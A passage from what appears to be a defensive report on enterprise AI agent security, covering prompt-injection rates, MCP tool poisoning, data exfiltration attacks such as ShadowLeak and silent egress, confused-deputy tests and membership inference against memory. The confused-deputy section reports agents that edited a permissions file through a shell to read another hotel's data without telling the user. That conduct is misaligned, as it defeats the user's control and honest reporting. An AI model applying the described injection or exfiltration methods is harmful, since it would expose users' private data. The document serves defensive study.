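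One likely reason is that some situations are more vulnerable than others, which the average doesn't show. Imagine that 5 percent of an agent's tasks have a weakness that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of exploiting, and that the other 95 percent have no weakness. The average success rate is 0.5 percent per attempt, as before. But if an attacker makes 200 attempts against one randomly chosen task, the chance of success is only about 5 percent, because the attempts will almost certainly succeed if the task has the weakness and can't succeed otherwise. A company that doesn't know which of its tasks are vulnerable still has reason to worry.

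Attempts are also not independent of each other. If the model reliably recognizes a malicious request, ten rewordings of it will probably all fail. But an attacker who can see the agent's replies may learn from them and do better on later attempts. Wording that works once may also work against every other agent with the same model and safeguards. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Where a developer has published success rates for several attempt counts, a company should use those rates, and use the formula only to show why a small percentage is not reassuring by itself.

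### Defences inside one agent

Developers can train a model to resist injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and used it to train its production models. OpenAI credits this training with a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injection, where the user is the attacker. Indirect injection remains harder to resist. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, compared with an average of 3.77 percent in OpenAI's indirect tests. The 0.05 percent may understate how often the model fails against other direct attackers, since it was trained against GPT-Red.

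Detectors instead inspect incoming text before the agent acts on it. This is hard because companies send each other instructions all the time. He et al. got past a detector called PromptArmor with text that presented data theft as a routine step after onboarding a new colleague. The text contained none of the usual signs of an attack, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions. A detector strict enough to block it would probably also block genuine procedures.

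Another common defence, often called spotlighting, marks untrusted passages and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, explain its limit with a formula for the risk of a violation:

R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

Here q is the probability that the harmful text is still visible to the model after the defence acts, p_open is the chance of a violation when it is visible, and p_closed is the chance when it is not. Marking a passage leaves it visible, so q stays at 1 and the defence relies entirely on the model's behaviour. Removing the passage reduces q. Reddy and Gujral suggest that tagging outside email could have helped block EchoLeak, but by this reasoning tags alone would only have made the attack less likely to succeed. Alpay and Alpay tested their framework on two very small models, so their formula is more useful to a company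 than their measured rates.

AttriGuard, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, checks each tool call against the user's task. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns that step with a rewritten version of the outside content, which keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as an instruction. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed so that the two runs cannot differ for unrelated reasons. If the second run produces a call with much the same meaning, the user's request probably explains the call, and AttriGuard allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

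The finance agent would pass this test when it summarizes invoices and fail it when it tries to email the supplier list. However, AttriGuard might not catch a false account number, because it excludes cases where the user lets outside content fully determine a critical value, such as "pay this invoice to the account shown."

#### Adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) set the standard for testing these defences. Its adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against injection and jailbreaks, including spotlighting, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). A defence that stops every attack in a fixed collection may have learned only to recognise attacks that resemble those in the collection.

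He and colleagues adapted that attack method to test AttriGuard and a set of earlier defences. Their attacker knew the defence and the user's task, and could watch the agent's responses. Defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5 and 82.0 percent of the time. AttriGuard's failure rate rose from zero under fixed attacks to 6.6 percent under the adapted attack, with the model Gemini 2.5. AttriGuard improves on the earlier defences, but the result comes from the people who built it, and they do not claim that it is provably robust. An attacker with this much knowledge is unlikely in practice, since outsiders rarely see what the agent does.

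Stronger checks cost money and can prevent useful work. AttriGuard roughly doubled the amount of text the model processed and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 3 percent. CaMeL, which sets its plan before reading any outside content, also stopped all the fixed attacks, but it reduced task performance by about 20 percent and used five times as much text. Designs like CaMeL separate the part of the system that reads from the part that acts, so using them requires deciding where to place the boundaries.

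Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. They also found that many looked good because the benchmark tasks could be completed without outside content, so a defence could score well by ignoring it. An invoice agent has to act on what the invoice contains, so a company should check that a defence lets it do so.

### What the formal comparison proves

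Benchmarks cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Dongol instead defines security mathematically, by comparing an agent with a hypothetical reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, the software that allows or refuses calls, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker cannot use an injection to distinguish any two values of the user's data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

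This definition allows for disclosures that are part of the job. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar reveals only what a genuine request would have revealed, so Dongol does not count it as a leak. An injection that makes it also send her password reset code does count, because no genuine meeting request would have produced the code.

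Dongol's main result concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted content, the injection adds no leak through the content or order of the agent's messages. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If the monitor instead revokes the sending tool only after the agent has read a hostile email and then a secret, the secret can leak before the revocation.

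The framework also covers human approval. If a user approves a reply but the approval permits any use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up the approval first by sending private data. Tying the approval to the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs, to check such cases for 25 small example agents.

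For enterprise agents, the framework's exclusions matter at least as much as its theorem. The framework requires a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted content, so it excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as in the common ReAct loop. It also excludes multi-agent systems, hostile tools and injections that cause a harmful action without leaking data. A finance agent that pays the wrong account could therefore be perfectly secure by this definition. An agent whose monitor refuses every call could also meet the definition, so Dongol says a company must test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

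### Leaks behind a normal answer

Employees usually see an agent's final answer but not the calls that led to it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied how data can leave while that answer looks harmless. The test agent automatically previewed any web address it received. When a user asked it to summarize a page, the preview loaded the page's title and hidden description into the context along with its text. These contained instructions to make a web request that included a secret. The agent made the request, then returned an ordinary summary.

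In 480 runs by Lan and colleagues, the attack succeeded about 89 percent of the time, and checks on the final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. The runs used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, with almost no standing instructions and the secret placed directly in its context, so the success rate does not show how often the attack would work on current enterprise agents. The missed detections matter more, because a check that reads only the answer cannot detect a web request, whichever model makes it.

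Splitting the secret over several requests made detection even harder. It cut the amount leaked per request by 73 percent and got past simple filters that inspect one request at a time. Changing the prompt gave limited protection. Restricting the domains the agent could contact, and following redirects to their final destination, worked considerably better. The choice of approved domains matters, because in EchoLeak an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request to an unapproved address.

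Sometimes the company's own monitoring cannot detect the request either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the company's devices. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

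Tian and colleagues found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. They compared 12,000 pairs of results, each from a model given the same task once as text and once with working tools in an isolated environment. Harm occurred with tools in 347 cases, and in 291 of those the model had passed the text check. The two results came from separate runs, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Even so, a company that graded its agents on their answers would have missed most of the harm. It needs records of the agents' tool calls and network requests.

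### What the partition changes

Dividing agents by domain changes what an exposed agent can do after an injection misleads it, but does not make the agent's model better at telling instructions from data. The support agent reads the same tickets with the same model as before, so an injection is about as likely to mislead it.

In the invented company with four domains, suppose an attacker sends the support agent 200 tickets, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of success. With or without the partition, the attacker succeeds once on average and has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The partition reduces the number of records a success exposes from 53,200 for an undivided agent to 40,000 for a separate support agent. If software also limits each ticket to its own customer's record, a success exposes one record.

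A partition can also stop attacks that need another domain's tools, such as an injected instruction for the support agent to issue a payment. In a test that counts only completed payments, the attack success rate would fall even though the model would be no more resistant to injection.

The partition offers no such protection against data-flow attacks, such as a false account number on an invoice. A successful attack can also spread beyond the exposed agent through memory or messages. A company should therefore combine the injection rate it measures for each agent with that agent's influenced reach.

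## Judging exposure to malicious tools and misused tool calls

A company has to judge separately what a misled agent could do with sound tools and whether any of its tools is malicious. A finance agent's payment tool can work correctly and still pay the wrong company if someone has misled the agent. A currency converter can return correct rates and also copy every invoice it receives to a stranger. Inspecting the tools could reveal the converter's copying, but it would find nothing wrong with the payment tool.

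### Sound tools and the confused deputy

A sound tool can cause harm when the agent calling it is a confused deputy, like the assistant that fetched a repository for a developer who had no access to it. The usual remedy is for the tool to check that the caller is entitled to what it requests. *The Stochastic Deputy* explains why this check can fail when the caller is a language model.

Suppose many hotels share the same management software, and a manager who runs three of them asks an agent about one. The agent passes that hotel's identifier to a tool, which checks that the manager has access to the hotel and returns its reservations. In conventional software, the program's code determines which identifier is passed, so an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential. A model chooses the identifier based on everything in its context, which may include an attacker's email.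 If the email causes the model to pass the identifier of another of the manager's hotels, the check still succeeds because the manager has access to all three.

A deputy is "stochastic" if it has more authority than the current request needs and chooses which part to use, may choose differently given the same input, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing cannot certify such a deputy, because a series of successful trials bounds the failure rate but doesn't rule out failure.

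The paper's security goal, scope confinement, therefore assumes that the attacker fully controls the model. Let E(p) be the set of tenants (here, hotels) that user p may access, and let σ be any sequence of tool calls in p's session. Scope confinement requires that

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t in E(p).

In other words, whatever calls the attacker chooses, the results contain only rows from tenants that the user may access. The design relies on five invariants, which are properties that the software should always maintain:

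1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. The server learns the user's tenants only from a token with a verified signature from the identity provider, the service that handles logins. It ignores any other claim about identity in the request.
3. Code below the individual tools adds the tenant filter to every query, so a programmer who writes a new tool cannot forget it.
4. The filter covers every tenant-owned table that a query uses, including the ones it joins to the main table.
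5. Every result passes through one function that masks personal data, such as phone numbers and dates of birth.

The fourth is easy to miss. In the database the researchers studied, one link between tables led to another hotel's data in 15.72 percent of rows. A query that filtered only the first table would have returned the names and contact details of other hotels' guests.

The same reasoning applies to domains. A personnel tool should take the department from the agent's verified credential, not from an argument the model writes.

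### What the tests of the stochastic deputy found

The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In each trial, the user was entitled to data from three hotels but was working on only one, and any result containing another hotel's rows counted as a leak. In the most informative trials, the user made an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures to prepare a comparison.

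| Version of the tool | Trials with the ordinary request | Agents seen trying to read another hotel's data | Leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotel is an argument | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| Hotel is an argument, and the prompt forbids reading other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12 |

The first row shows 26 leaks from 26 attempts because the tool's code serves any hotel the user is entitled to, so more trials could not have changed the result. The models differed in whether they tried. Claude complied with the ordinary request in all 18 trials, although it refused all 26 obvious injections against the same version of the tool. The three GPT-5.6 models refused both kinds of request. A model's resistance to hostile-looking text is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a routine request that it should question.

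The prompt prevented every leak in 33 trials, but the true leak rate could be as high as 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. The protection also depends on the instruction staying in the prompt.

With the hotel argument removed, no agent got another hotel's data through the tool. Twelve agents got it by using a command shell to change the server's setting for which hotel they were working on, which the test stored in an ordinary file. Five agents created a new file and seven edited the one they had been given, and none told the user. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar file paths, so it missed the seven edits. Eleven of the twelve agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4 mini. Claude didn't do this in any trial, even with a shell.

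The production system puts the user's tenants in a signed token instead of an editable file, and its server rejected every altered, unsigned or expired token the researchers tried. Reviewers should check what else an agent can reach before counting a tool's interface as a boundary, because an agent with a shell may be able to edit the file that sets its permissions.

Scope confinement is a weaker guarantee than the experiment may suggest. The user was entitled to access all three hotels' data, so none of the 26 leaks in the first row violates the definition. The version without a hotel argument stopped those reads because it tied the session to one hotel, which the definition does not require. If a finance agent's credential covers three subsidiaries, a misled agent could read data from all three and still satisfy scope confinement. To prevent this, the company would need to issue a credential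 that covers only the subsidiary the task concerns.

The evidence comes from one database run by the researchers' own organization. Its production version adds the filter in application code, so any code that connects to the database by another route can read every tenant's data. The researchers prefer enforcement inside the database but tested it only on a local copy.

### How a hostile tool influences an agent

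Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and can run on the company's machine or the supplier's. When an agent connects, the server sends each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its arguments. The harness puts these into the model's context, and the server executes the agent's calls and returns the results. Shaikh and Montaruli point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) that the supplier can therefore put text into the model's context through the description, the schema and the result.

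A supplier can hide instructions in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. The attack can work without the agent calling the poisoned tool, in which case a log of tool calls would list only trusted tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the description of a supposed security tool tells the agent to read a private key before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent uses its legitimate file tool to read the key. Another poisoned description tells the agent to send all email through a relay address, so the legitimate email tool delivers the user's message to the attacker.

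Attackers can also write descriptions to make the model choose the hostile tool. In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested tools described as improved versions of standard ones, and tools falsely described as a required first step. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, which treats writing the description as an optimization problem, so attackers don't need to find persuasive wording by hand.

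The content a tool returns can be harmful too. Lin and colleagues' examples include a success message that adds a money transfer as the next step, and a false error message that recommends a "backup" tool the attacker controls. This is indirect prompt injection, but the tool's supplier can choose when to send it and tailor it to the call.

A tool can change after the company approves it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The supplier may alter the description, the code or both. If only the code changes, the model may have nothing suspicious to read.

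### How often poisoned tools succeed

MCPTox, the best-known benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Wang, Gao and colleagues wrote 1,348 attacks for these servers and tested 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model proposed the harmful call to a legitimate tool. The attack success rate averaged 36.5 percent and was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8 percent. Every model refused fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

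*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 438 MCPTox scenarios on newer models and compared the results with those from three benchmarks that put instructions in ordinary web pages, documents and other tool results. The rates below are for models without added defences.

| Model | Attack success rate, ordinary content | Attack success rate, MCPTox |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 9.6% |
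| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.6–6.2% | 38.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.6–3.1% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.0–6.2% | 66.4% |

Every model was much more vulnerable to a poisoned tool than to a poisoned document. One likely reason is that a tool's description is supposed to contain instructions for using it, so an extra instruction there looks normal. But the gap may be exaggerated, because two of the document benchmarks date from 2024 and developers may have trained their models against similar attacks. Even so, a good score on document injection is weak evidence that an agent can safely use an untrusted tool.

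Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026, with 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups. Eleven of the setups used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and the twelfth called the model directly. Each run connected the agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, gave it a harmless task, and planted a fake secret in its files. The overall attack success rate was 22.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4 percent, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest, at 49.7 percent. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 12.4 percent.

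Those successes include calls that never sent data over the network. The researchers' monitoring server received a request in about 8 percent of all valid runs, and the secret in about 3 percent. These stricter figures probably understate the danger, because half of the successful attacks used the malicious server's own tools. Those tools only recorded the call during the test, but a real attacker's tool could have kept whatever the agent sent.

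The choice of framework made less difference overall. Nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23 and 26 percent, and none deliberately checked descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, mainly because it rejects two tools with the same name. That blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious tool copied a legitimate tool's name.

Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to exploit because they followed instructions better. The 2026 results do not support this as a general rule. Anthropic's newest models all had rates below 2 percent, while Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for its predecessor.

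All of these attacks used fixed wording, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. A poisoned description also exposes the agent to attack again with every task, so even a 0.4 percent success rate per run can become a substantial risk over many runs.

### The postmark-mcp package

The postmark-mcp package shows that a malicious tool can steal data without misleading the model. Someone published it on npm, the public JavaScript package registry, as a tool that let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

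Koi Security, which discovered the theft, found that versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email to the attacker. OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version and the method. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports Koi's estimate that the package may have exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails, but notes that the true number may be smaller.

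Postmark says the attacker built trust over 15 versions, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, 2025 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for only two days, and a company that judged it by the number of versions would have mistaken them for a track record.

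A more resistant model would not have helped, because the agent's calls were correct and the tool added the extra recipient afterward. A list of approved network destinations might not have helped either, since a blind copy leaves through the same email service as the original. A company could have caught the theft by comparing the recipients in the agent's call with those in the email service's log. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have prevented the theft. After the developer deleted the package from npm, existing installations kept running the malicious code, so companies had to remove it themselves.

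### Reviewing one tool

The reviewer should first check who supplies the tool. The Postmark case shows that a familiar name in the package title does not prove who supplied it, so the reviewer should look for a link to the package on the supplier's website. The reviewer should also name an employee responsible for the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four software organizations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of the MCP software said the application that hosts the agent should review tool calls. LangChain said validation did not belong in its library. Microsoft said its documentation already treats MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the checking to the company that installs the tool.

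The reviewer then records the tool's effective capabilities, as they would for an agent, rather than relying on its description. A tool that runs on the supplier's machine can keep any data the agent sends it. Some dangers appear only when an agent combines tools, so the system needs limits on combinations of calls as well as a review of each tool.

Next, the reviewer lists every argument and decides whether the model needs to control it. A payment tool for the invented company's finance agent might work as follows.

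| Value | Source | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Model | The invoice is approved and unpaid |
| Amount | Approved invoice record | Within the payment limit |
| Supplier's bank account | Vendor record | The model cannot override it |
| Paying subsidiary | Agent's credential | The model cannot override it |
| Payment reference | Model | Fixed format and length |

Unlike a naive version that lets the model fill in all five values, this tool never takes an account number from the model, so a false account number in an invoice can't change where the money goes. An attacker could still succeed by changing the vendor record or getting a false invoice approved, so those processes need their own checks.

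The reviewer also checks whether the company has pinned the tool, so that it keeps using the approved version until someone approves another. Pinning needs to cover both the tool's code and its text. For the text, Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each description and schema. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. None of the frameworks they tested compared descriptions over time. A hash of the description would not reveal a change like the one in postmark-mcp if the supplier altered only the code. If the tool runs on the supplier's machine, the company cannot pin the code, so it should give the tool less data and authority.

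Automatic scanning of tool descriptions can help, but it misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly ones that sensibly recommended another tool. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes an attack called ShareLock that spreads its instructions over several descriptions, so the reviewer should read all of an agent's tool descriptions together rather than one at a time.

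Finally, the company decides what happens when the tool changes. The safest rule is to block the new version until someone has reviewed it. Zhao and colleagues' defence does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. The defence inspects each skill before its first use, stores the verdict, and treats any modified version as new. The inspector is a language model and can make mistakes, so a person should also review changes to tools that can move money or send data outside. Urgent security fixes need a faster route through the same review, or the company may stay on a version with a known flaw.

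### Hostile tools in a partitioned system

A hostile tool registered only with the HR agent can put text only in that agent's context. The tool's supplier sees only the data the agent sends in its calls, but a poisoned tool description may lead the agent to send more or to misuse HR's other tools. For planning, the company should assume that the supplier can use everything the HR agent can reach directly.

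In the invented company, suppose exactly one of the 24 tools becomes malicious, and each is equally likely to do so. With a single agent, the tool could expose all 53,200 records. With four domain agents, the average exposure is (6 × 40,000 + 5 × 1,200 + 7 × 9,000 + 6 × 3,000) ÷ 24 = 13,625 records. Partitioning therefore reduces the average exposure by about three quarters, though it does not make a tool less likely to become malicious.

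That reduction assumes the domains share no tools. If all four agents install the same email tool and its supplier adds a hidden recipient, the theft affects every domain. The hostile tool's text can also reach the finance agent if the HR agent includes it in a message, so the calculation should use influenced reach wherever agents exchange free text.

A malicious tool can bypass the partition by exploiting a flaw in the software that connects agents to it. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes an attack on mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to MCP servers. A vulnerable version let a malicious server execute any command on the machine running mcp-remote. If the HR and finance agents run on that machine under the same account, a malicious HR tool could read the finance agent's credentials. Each domain's MCP software therefore needs its own operating-system account, and preferably its own machine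 or container, with no access to another domain's files.

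## Judging exposure to membership inference

An attacker can learn something from an HR agent by asking it ordinary questions, without injecting instructions or supplying a hostile tool. For example, a manager could study the answers for signs that a colleague has a disciplinary file. Membership inference formalizes this as a test whose accuracy can be measured. A company judges its exposure by asking how well such a test could work against each of its stores and who could run it.

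### A test between "in" and "out"

The attacker starts with a candidate record, such as a statement that a named employee received a written warning in March, and tries to determine whether it is in the system's data. The attack gives the record a score, and the attacker declares it "in" if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of records in the data that the attacker correctly declares "in". The false positive rate is the share of absent records that the attacker wrongly declares "in". Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

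Researchers used to report an attack's average accuracy, which can hide whether the attack can reliably identify any members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack guessed that an image was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it was low, meaning that the model predicted it well. It was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found no members.

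An attack can also be a serious breach for some people even when its average accuracy is close to chance. For example, an attack that identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.05 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, and most later work does so.

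Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, compares the target model with models that the attacker trains. Some of these "shadow" models have the candidate record in their training data and others do not. The attacker measures each one's loss ℓ on the record, fits a bell curve to each group, and computes

Λ = p(ℓ | in) ÷ p(ℓ | out)

for the loss that the target model shows. Suppose the losses average 1.0 for models trained with the record and 2.0 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. If the target's loss is 1.2, that value is about 6.5 times as likely under "in" as under "out". The comparison corrects for the fact that some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic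 Assumptions* (2026) describes it as still widely regarded as the best attack of its kind in that range.

To run LiRA, an attacker must obtain the model's loss on the record, know roughly how the company trained the model, and have similar data for training the shadow models. An employee who sees only an agent's written replies has none of this.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the attacker thought beforehand that the record was in the store with probability π, a positive result raises that to

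0.20π ÷ (0.20π + 0.01(1 − π)).

An attacker who starts at one half ends up 95 percent certain. One who starts at 1 percent ends up only 17 percent certain.

Suppose that 12 of the invented company's 1,200 employees have a disciplinary file, and a curious colleague tests all 1,200 names. The attack flags 2.4 of the 12 on average, along with 11.9 of the other 1,188, so most of the flags are wrong. The same attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already suspects a particular person. A colleague who saw someone leave a tense meeting with HR may already think there is a 50 percent chance that the person has a file. A positive result would raise that probability to about 95 percent, while a negative result would lower it only to about 45 percent.

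A company therefore can't dismiss an attack just because few people are in the store. It should work out the result for an attacker who already has reason to suspect that a particular person is in it, because that attacker is the most likely to try.

### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own material, for example on old HR tickets so that the agent learns the company's HR procedures. Most evidence about what fine-tuning reveals comes from attacks on pre-training, the much larger first stage of training.

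Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For models trained the usual way, with one pass over the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Attackers with this much access and computing power therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

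Flawed test sets inflated the AUCs of around 0.8 that earlier papers had reported for much weaker attacks. The researchers could not see the training data, so they treated text from before the model's cutoff date as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can succeed on such a test by detecting mentions of recent events. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks of this type often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. A company could make the same mistake by testing its HR model with the files of long-serving staff as members and those of new hires as non-members. It can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of files before training and using those as the non-members.

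The AUC averages over all thresholds, so a modest value does not rule out that the attack identifies a few records with near certainty.

#### Whether smaller sets leak more

Partitioning could make fine-tuning riskier. If each domain trains its own model, HR's model learns from a few thousand documents instead of the whole company's, and it may memorize each one more thoroughly. An experiment by Hayes and colleagues suggests this but doesn't prove it. They trained one model for a single pass over a full dataset and an identical model for two passes over half of it. The membership inference AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Because dataset size and the number of passes both changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, which is a reason to expect more leakage than from a single pass over web text, but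 the experiment measured pre-training, and its AUCs do not carry over to fine-tuning.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on unseen test data to its loss on training data. Checking this ratio takes less computation than running the attack. If the HR model's loss averages 1.0 on its training files and 2.0 on similar files held back from training, the ratio is 2, and the model has learned something specific to its training files. The company can calculate the ratio for each domain's model and train for fewer passes where it is high. Because the ratio is based on average losses, it can miss a single unusual file that the model has memorized.

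### Retrieval stores

The model has not trained on the documents in a retrieval store, so its loss reveals nothing about them. The signal depends on whether the search finds the candidate document and whether that document affects the answer. Attackers who can see more than the answer may not need the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* notes that the search's ranking scores can reveal that a document is present, so an agent should not pass those scores on to users or other agents.

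In the early attacks, the attacker asked the system directly whether a document was in its database. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, by Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, is one of the first papers on the subject and is now of historical interest. *Riddle Me This!* (2025), by Naseh and colleagues, replaced the direct question with several innocuous ones that the candidate document would answer, and added up the results. Other researchers gave the system half a document to continue, or a passage with words blanked out. All of these methods work through ordinary conversation, but the attacker needs a copy of the document, or at least a good idea of its contents, to write the prompts.

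### Agent memory

Memory is harder to attack this way because an agent often compresses a long conversation into one short statement, and because related memories let it guess things it never stored. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) presents an attack designed for this case. An auxiliary model writes five questions about different details of the candidate statement, and each question also asks the agent how it knows the answer. Another model scores how well the replies match the statement, and the attacker averages the scores.

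The follow-up question matters most. Without it, the attack's true positive rate at 1 percent false positives fell to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's memory records that a user has a store's credit card app and that the app sends out promotions. The candidate statement, which the agent has never stored, is that she uses the app to receive promotions. The agent confirms this when asked directly, but when asked for its grounds, it says that she "likely" does, which reveals that it is inferring.

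Chen and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the replies, a gray-box attacker also sees the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a white-box attacker sees the memories the agent retrieved. The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1 percent for one memory system, Mem0, on three sets of conversations. The comparison attack is the method from *Riddle Me This!*, which Chen and colleagues adapted to memory, so its figures don't show how well it works on document stores.

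| Attack | Access | PerLTQA | LoCoMo | MSC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapted from *Riddle Me This!* | Black-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| MRMMIA | Black-box | 72.1% | 45.2% | 83.8% |
| Adapted from *Riddle Me This!* | Gray-box | 26.0% | 13.5% | 49.5% |
| MRMMIA | Gray-box | 78.3% | 55.9% | 87.2% |
| Adapted from *Riddle Me This!* | White-box | 69.0% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| MRMMIA | White-box | 96.3% | 87.5% | 98.8% |

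The attack with a zero in the first column had an AUC of 0.97 on the same data, which illustrates Carlini and colleagues' point.

With the black-box figures for PerLTQA, a positive result multiplies the attacker's odds by about 72. An attacker who began at 1 percent would be 42 percent certain after one positive, compared with 17 percent in the earlier example. But several features of the test favor the attacker. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker already had the exact wording of the candidate statement, and the conversations were about daily life. The agents also had no business tools. The result shows that ordinary conversation can be enough for membership inference, but the rates may be quite different for a current enterprise agent.

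#### Memories that never appear in the answer

An attacker may be able to infer that a record was in the context without asking about it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts from one invented user's profile and set it routine writing tasks. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the finished text whether a given fact had been in the context. At its default threshold, the classifier had a true positive rate of 63.8 percent and a false positive rate of 31.9 percent, so a positive result only doubles the attacker's odds that the fact was present. At a false positive rate of 2.4 percent, it found 14.0 percent of the facts that were present. A second language model that looked for the facts in the text found 8.2 percent at the same false positive rate. The difference suggests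 that facts can influence a text in ways that a reader would not notice.

The attacker in this experiment sees only text, but can query the same model beforehand with made-up profiles to learn what to look for. The study used one profile and 15 facts, so it is closer to a demonstration than an estimate of risk. It also measures whether a fact was in the model's context, not whether it was in the memory store. An agent that retrieves only the memories a task needs therefore exposes fewer facts to this attack.

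#### Why prompts are a weak defence

Chen and colleagues added an instruction that told the agent to treat memories as private and never to confirm or deny them. The true positive rate in the black-box test on PerLTQA fell from 72.1 to 68.9 percent.

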